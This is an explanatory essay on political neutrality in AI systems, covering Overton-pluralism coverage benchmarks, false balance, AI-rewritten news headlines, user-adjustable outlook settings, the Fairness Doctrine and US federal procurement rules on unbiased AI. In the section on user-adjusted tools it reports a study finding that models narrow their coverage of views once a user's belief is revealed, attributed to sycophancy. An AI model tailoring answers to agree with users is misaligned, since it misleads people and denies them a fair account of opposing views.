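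### Covering every reasonable view

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) proposed a more demanding standard for AI, called Overton pluralism. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as acceptable. A response meets the standard if it includes every reasonable answer to the question. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a large part of the population would agree with it.

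Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this into a score:

coverage = reasonable views the answer represents ÷ all reasonable views

They count a view as represented if the people who hold it rate the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average for how well it reflects their perspective. A weighted version counts each view by the share of people who hold it. Suppose an answer on bus strikes satisfies only the supporters of a minimum service and the supporters of arbitration, so neither Ruth nor Karl feels represented. Its coverage is 2/4, or 0.5, and its weighted coverage is 0.40 + 0.20, or 0.6.

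In the study, 1,208 Americans wrote their views on questions such as gun control, voted on one another's statements and rated answers from eight models. The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with distinct views, including six groups for gun control. Across 60 questions, the models' average coverage ranged from 0.35 to 0.41.

The weighted scores were worse in one way, because seven of the eight models scored below 0.52, the score for satisfying only the largest group on each question. People in a large group may disagree about whether an answer represents them, which makes an average of 4 hard to reach.

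Coverage rose to 0.69 when a view counted as represented if any of the eight models represented it. This is evidence for external pluralism, since someone who read all eight answers would find many more views than in any one of them. But few people will read eight answers, and part of the gain is probably luck, because eight attempts give a view more chances to reach the threshold.

The models date from early 2025, and developers can train models to cover more views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training fairly small models to include several perspectives in one answer. But better coverage may make a model look less neutral. On 15 political questions, people in a separate study tended to see the models with higher coverage as more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). This is weak evidence because it comes from only seven models, but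 a plausible explanation is that a bland answer from the political centre can look neutral while omitting other views.

### False balance, and who decides what is reasonable

Presenting several views can mislead readers when the evidence clearly favours one. *Balance as Bias* (Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, 2004) examined 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Climate scientists had largely agreed that humans were contributing to the warming, but about 53% of the articles gave roughly equal attention to that view and to the view that natural changes alone could explain it.

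This objection applies mainly to facts. Karl would learn nothing from hearing "the other side" of a correct figure, such as a 9% fall in bus drivers' pay. Whether the drivers should have the right to strike depends largely on values, so an answer with four views isn't falsely balanced.

Some people see false balance in questions of values too. After reading a balanced answer on school vouchers, which help parents pay for private schools, one participant in the study by Stray and colleagues wrote that "there are not two sides of this coin". But participants gave very low ratings to only 4% of the balanced answers, compared with 14% of the one-sided ones. Still, a minority that objects to balance can be right. In 1850, much of the American public supported slavery, so the Overton standard would have required a summarizer to include the case for it.

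Someone also has to draw up the list of views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result depends on who proposed the views, who judged them defensible, and what the researchers did when those judges disagreed. Possevino, for example, could have argued that his bibliography already included every reasonable author. In the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, about 60 Americans answered each question. A view held by one person in a hundred would be missing from a random group of that size more often than not. Wikipedia's rule can instead leave out a popular view that few reliable sources discuss.

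### Rewriting one text for both sides

A tool that serves everyone also needs wording that people on both sides will accept. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested whether AI can supply such wording. They took ten opinion headlines, with their subheadings, from the liberal American broadcaster MSNBC, choosing ones that conservatives especially distrusted. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote them.

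In one experiment, the model could only replace emotive words with milder ones. In a headline about President Trump and the Civil Rights Act, "attack" became "criticism" and "a license to discriminate" became "a permission to discriminate". When 176 conservatives rated the headlines from 1 to 7, the milder words had no detectable effect on trust (an increase of 0.05 points, 95% CI −0.07 to 0.17).

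In a later experiment, the model could also restructure the text. It described Trump's action as "viewed as permitting discrimination" and separated the stated aim, simpler hiring regulations, from the possible result. This rewriting raised conservatives' trust by 0.37 points, and liberals' trust also rose by 0.16. The two groups combined also became slightly more willing to consider the article's perspective.

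But the rewritten headline also makes a weaker claim. When other conservatives compared the original and restructured versions, they thought a factual claim had changed in 38% of cases, compared with 24% for the word swaps. The model also had instructions to match a conservative communication style, so readers may have trusted the text more because it was tailored to sound familiar rather than because it was neutral. Ten headlines from one liberal broadcaster can't show whether the method would make conservative news more acceptable to liberals.

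Feroz and Kunst had AI models play the participants as well. The simulated conservatives found the milder words clearly more trustworthy, but the real ones did not. A company that tested its wording only on simulated readers could therefore adopt a change that has no effect on real ones.

### A tool that each user adjusts

Suppose a summarizer gives everyone the two most popular positions on strikes, which are to require a minimum service and to add no new limits. Its maker then adds a setting for political outlook, and all users pick the position they already hold.

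| | Views available across society | Views each user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer for everyone | 2 | 2 |
| Each user picks an outlook | 4 | 1 |

Personal settings can therefore widen the range of views available across society while narrowing the range each person sees. Karl gets a proper account of his own view for the first time but no longer hears any others. If people used the setting to explore views they didn't hold, each of them could see all four.

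There is little evidence of which would happen. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models cover fewer views once a user's belief is revealed, and attributes this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Hagar's notes about party had a similar effect on citations. Neither study tested settings that users chose, so they mainly show that an answer can narrow without anyone asking for it.

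People may not be very tempted to pick their own side. In the study by Stray and colleagues, participants rated answers that took their side as fairer than balanced ones by an average of only 2% or less. Many users might therefore be content with a balanced default. The result also suggests that people barely notice unfairness in their own favour, so a company can't rely on users to report it.

A safer design would let users adjust the subject and the level of detail but not remove opposing views. Karl could ask for more about stranded passengers, and the answer would still include the union's case. If he wanted only the arguments for a ban, he could ask for them in that conversation, but the tool wouldn't apply that request to next month's question.

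### When a government defines neutrality

Governments can also require balance. From 1949 to 1987, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, required them to cover controversial public issues and to air contrasting views. This policy, the Fairness Doctrine, did not require equal time. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1969, partly because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted to broadcast. Five years later, the court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right of reply in newspapers.

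Some of the best evidence that the doctrine influenced the public comes from cigarette advertising. In 1967, the FCC ruled that stations with cigarette commercials also had to broadcast messages about the dangers of smoking. Cigarette consumption per adult fell until 1970. Congress then banned the commercials from January 1971, most of the free warnings disappeared with them, and consumption rose for a few years. Other things were changing too, but the timing suggests that the warnings had reduced smoking.

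The doctrine was also open to abuse. In a 1976 book, the former CBS News president Fred Friendly described how Democrats in the 1960s had used fairness complaints to pressure stations that carried right-wing programmes. A station could avoid such complaints by dropping controversial subjects.

Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa's *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997) found that news and talk formats grew from about 7% of AM radio stations in 1987 to about 28% in 1995. This fits the FCC's conclusion that the doctrine had discouraged discussion. But music was moving to FM anyway, and satellite links had made national talk shows cheap to distribute. Many of the most successful new programmes were conservative, so listeners had more talk to choose from but not necessarily more balance within each programme.

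The United States now has rules about neutral AI, but only for systems the federal government buys. President Trump set out two principles in a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. In a December memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House budget office (OMB) explained how agencies must apply them. Under truth-seeking, language models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under ideological neutrality, they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

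The ban on built-in judgments has large gaps. It covers only intentional judgments, so it would not apply to a bias that a model picked up from its training texts or its raters' habits. A model with an openly stated outlook might comply, since users could see it. Neither principle determines whether an answer about bus strikes should include two positions or four.

In practice, the memo mostly requires documentation. Sellers must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and testing, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies may also ask about system prompts and the results of bias tests, and they can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation. The rules don't bind national security systems, and agencies don't have to apply them to free open-source models. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for letting sellers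 evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

Agencies spent much of 2026 putting the memo into effect. The Energy Department issued instructions to its purchasing staff in May, in *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (DOE, 2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause on AI. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia raised objections, some of them to the clause's "unbiased AI principles". *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the final clause included some of the changes industry groups had requested and had a start date of 19 October. The GSA issued it ahead of formal rulemaking, so the wording may still change. The Pentagon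 has also sent its buyers guidance, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

A government has a good claim to set standards for tools it pays for. A civil servant who summarizes public comments on a strike law should not unknowingly pass on a developer's politics. Without an official standard, executives at a few companies decide privately what counts as balanced, and voters can't remove them.

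But the government is a party to many of the disputes that these tools summarize. If the government had proposed the ban on bus strikes, the officials judging whether a summary was neutral would have a stake in the answer. The title of Trump's order names only one kind of bias. A seller who fears losing a contract may also tone down criticism of the president without being asked, as Le Breton toned down the *Encyclopédie*. China's content rules show how far an official definition can go, though they govern what the public sees, not just what agencies buy, as the American rules do.

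Extending the American rules to chatbots for the general public would be much harder. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance, although courts haven't settled how far a chatbot's answers count as speech. A company might still sell the public the version it adapted for the government, because maintaining two costs more.

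Rules that require testing are easier to defend than an official definition of neutrality, because critics from any party can use the results. The memo mentions one suitable test, in which a developer gives a model matched pairs of political requests. But sellers don't have to show the results unless an agency asks, and the public may never see them. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise, and a later administration could keep the paperwork requirements and write its own definition of bias.
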